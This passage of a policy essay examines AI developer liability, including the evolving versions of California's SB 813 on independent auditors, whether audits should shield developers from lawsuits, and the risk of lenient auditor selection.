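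The public would bear the remaining losses, as it does now without a scheme. A legislature could charge developers for that protection, though the fee would depend on the same uncertain probabilities. Insurance would not help anyone who has no legal claim to compensation, as at Pirbright.

### Whether an audit should protect a developer

An insurer setting a premium would want to know whether a developer's safeguards work, and a court may want to know the same when deciding whether the developer was careless. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state approve expert auditors called independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to use them. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, originally offered developers much stronger protection in return. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the earlier versions, and LegiScan's *CA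 SB813* (2026) lists the dates of the amendments.

| Version | What certification or an audit would do for a developer facing a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification would be a defence to claims for injury or property damage |
| May 2025 | The court would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise |
| Enacted in September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

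Pillsbury, a law firm, called the first version a "certification shield". The May version was weaker than it may look, because claimants suing for negligence already have to prove a lack of reasonable care. It would mainly have hurt claimants who had no direct evidence of carelessness and hoped the court would infer it from the accident.

According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of the final wording is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts already consider whether a defendant followed good industry practice, so the clause may add little in negligence cases. A developer's care should not matter in a strict liability case, but the clause covers any action alleging that AI caused harm, so developers may argue that an audit counts there too. The wording does not require the audit to help the developer, and a claimant could use an audit report that listed faults the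 company never fixed.

No audit can qualify until the state identifies the standards. An executive order brought the deadline for publishing the criteria for approved auditors forward to May 2027. Before the bill passed, BSA, a software industry group, told legislators that a state framework for these auditors was premature.

Supporters of a stronger liability shield can argue that developers need a reason to volunteer for audits. An audit costs money and creates a written record of the company's weaknesses, which a claimant's lawyer may later obtain. Without protection, the company's own lawyers may advise against an audit. With a clear standard, a careful company would also know in advance what it has to do, whereas a jury decides only after an accident whether its precautions were reasonable.

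Shielding certified developers from lawsuits is harder to justify while standards are so undeveloped. SB 813 lets a developer pay its auditor market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But the developer can still choose the auditor, and the Gujarat experiment gives reason to fear that lenient auditors will get more work. If a certificate also blocked lawsuits, it would be far more valuable to developers, and they would have more reason to seek lenient auditors. The victims of a bad audit would have no say in choosing the auditor.

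An audit can also be out of date or cover the wrong system, as a favourable audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 would have. Under the enacted law, OpenAI could tell a jury about such an audit. Hugging Face could reply that most of the agents ran on a different model and that staff had received an alert on 27 June, and the jury could consider all of this. Under the March 2025 version, a certificate covering the right model might have ended the case before anyone asked about the alert.

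A legislature that wants more developers to volunteer for audits could protect them from punitive damages if they pass a demanding one and promptly correct any faults it finds. Victims would still recover their actual losses. A developer would lose this protection if it hid something from the auditor or ignored a later warning, so its managers would have a reason to keep watching for problems after the audit.
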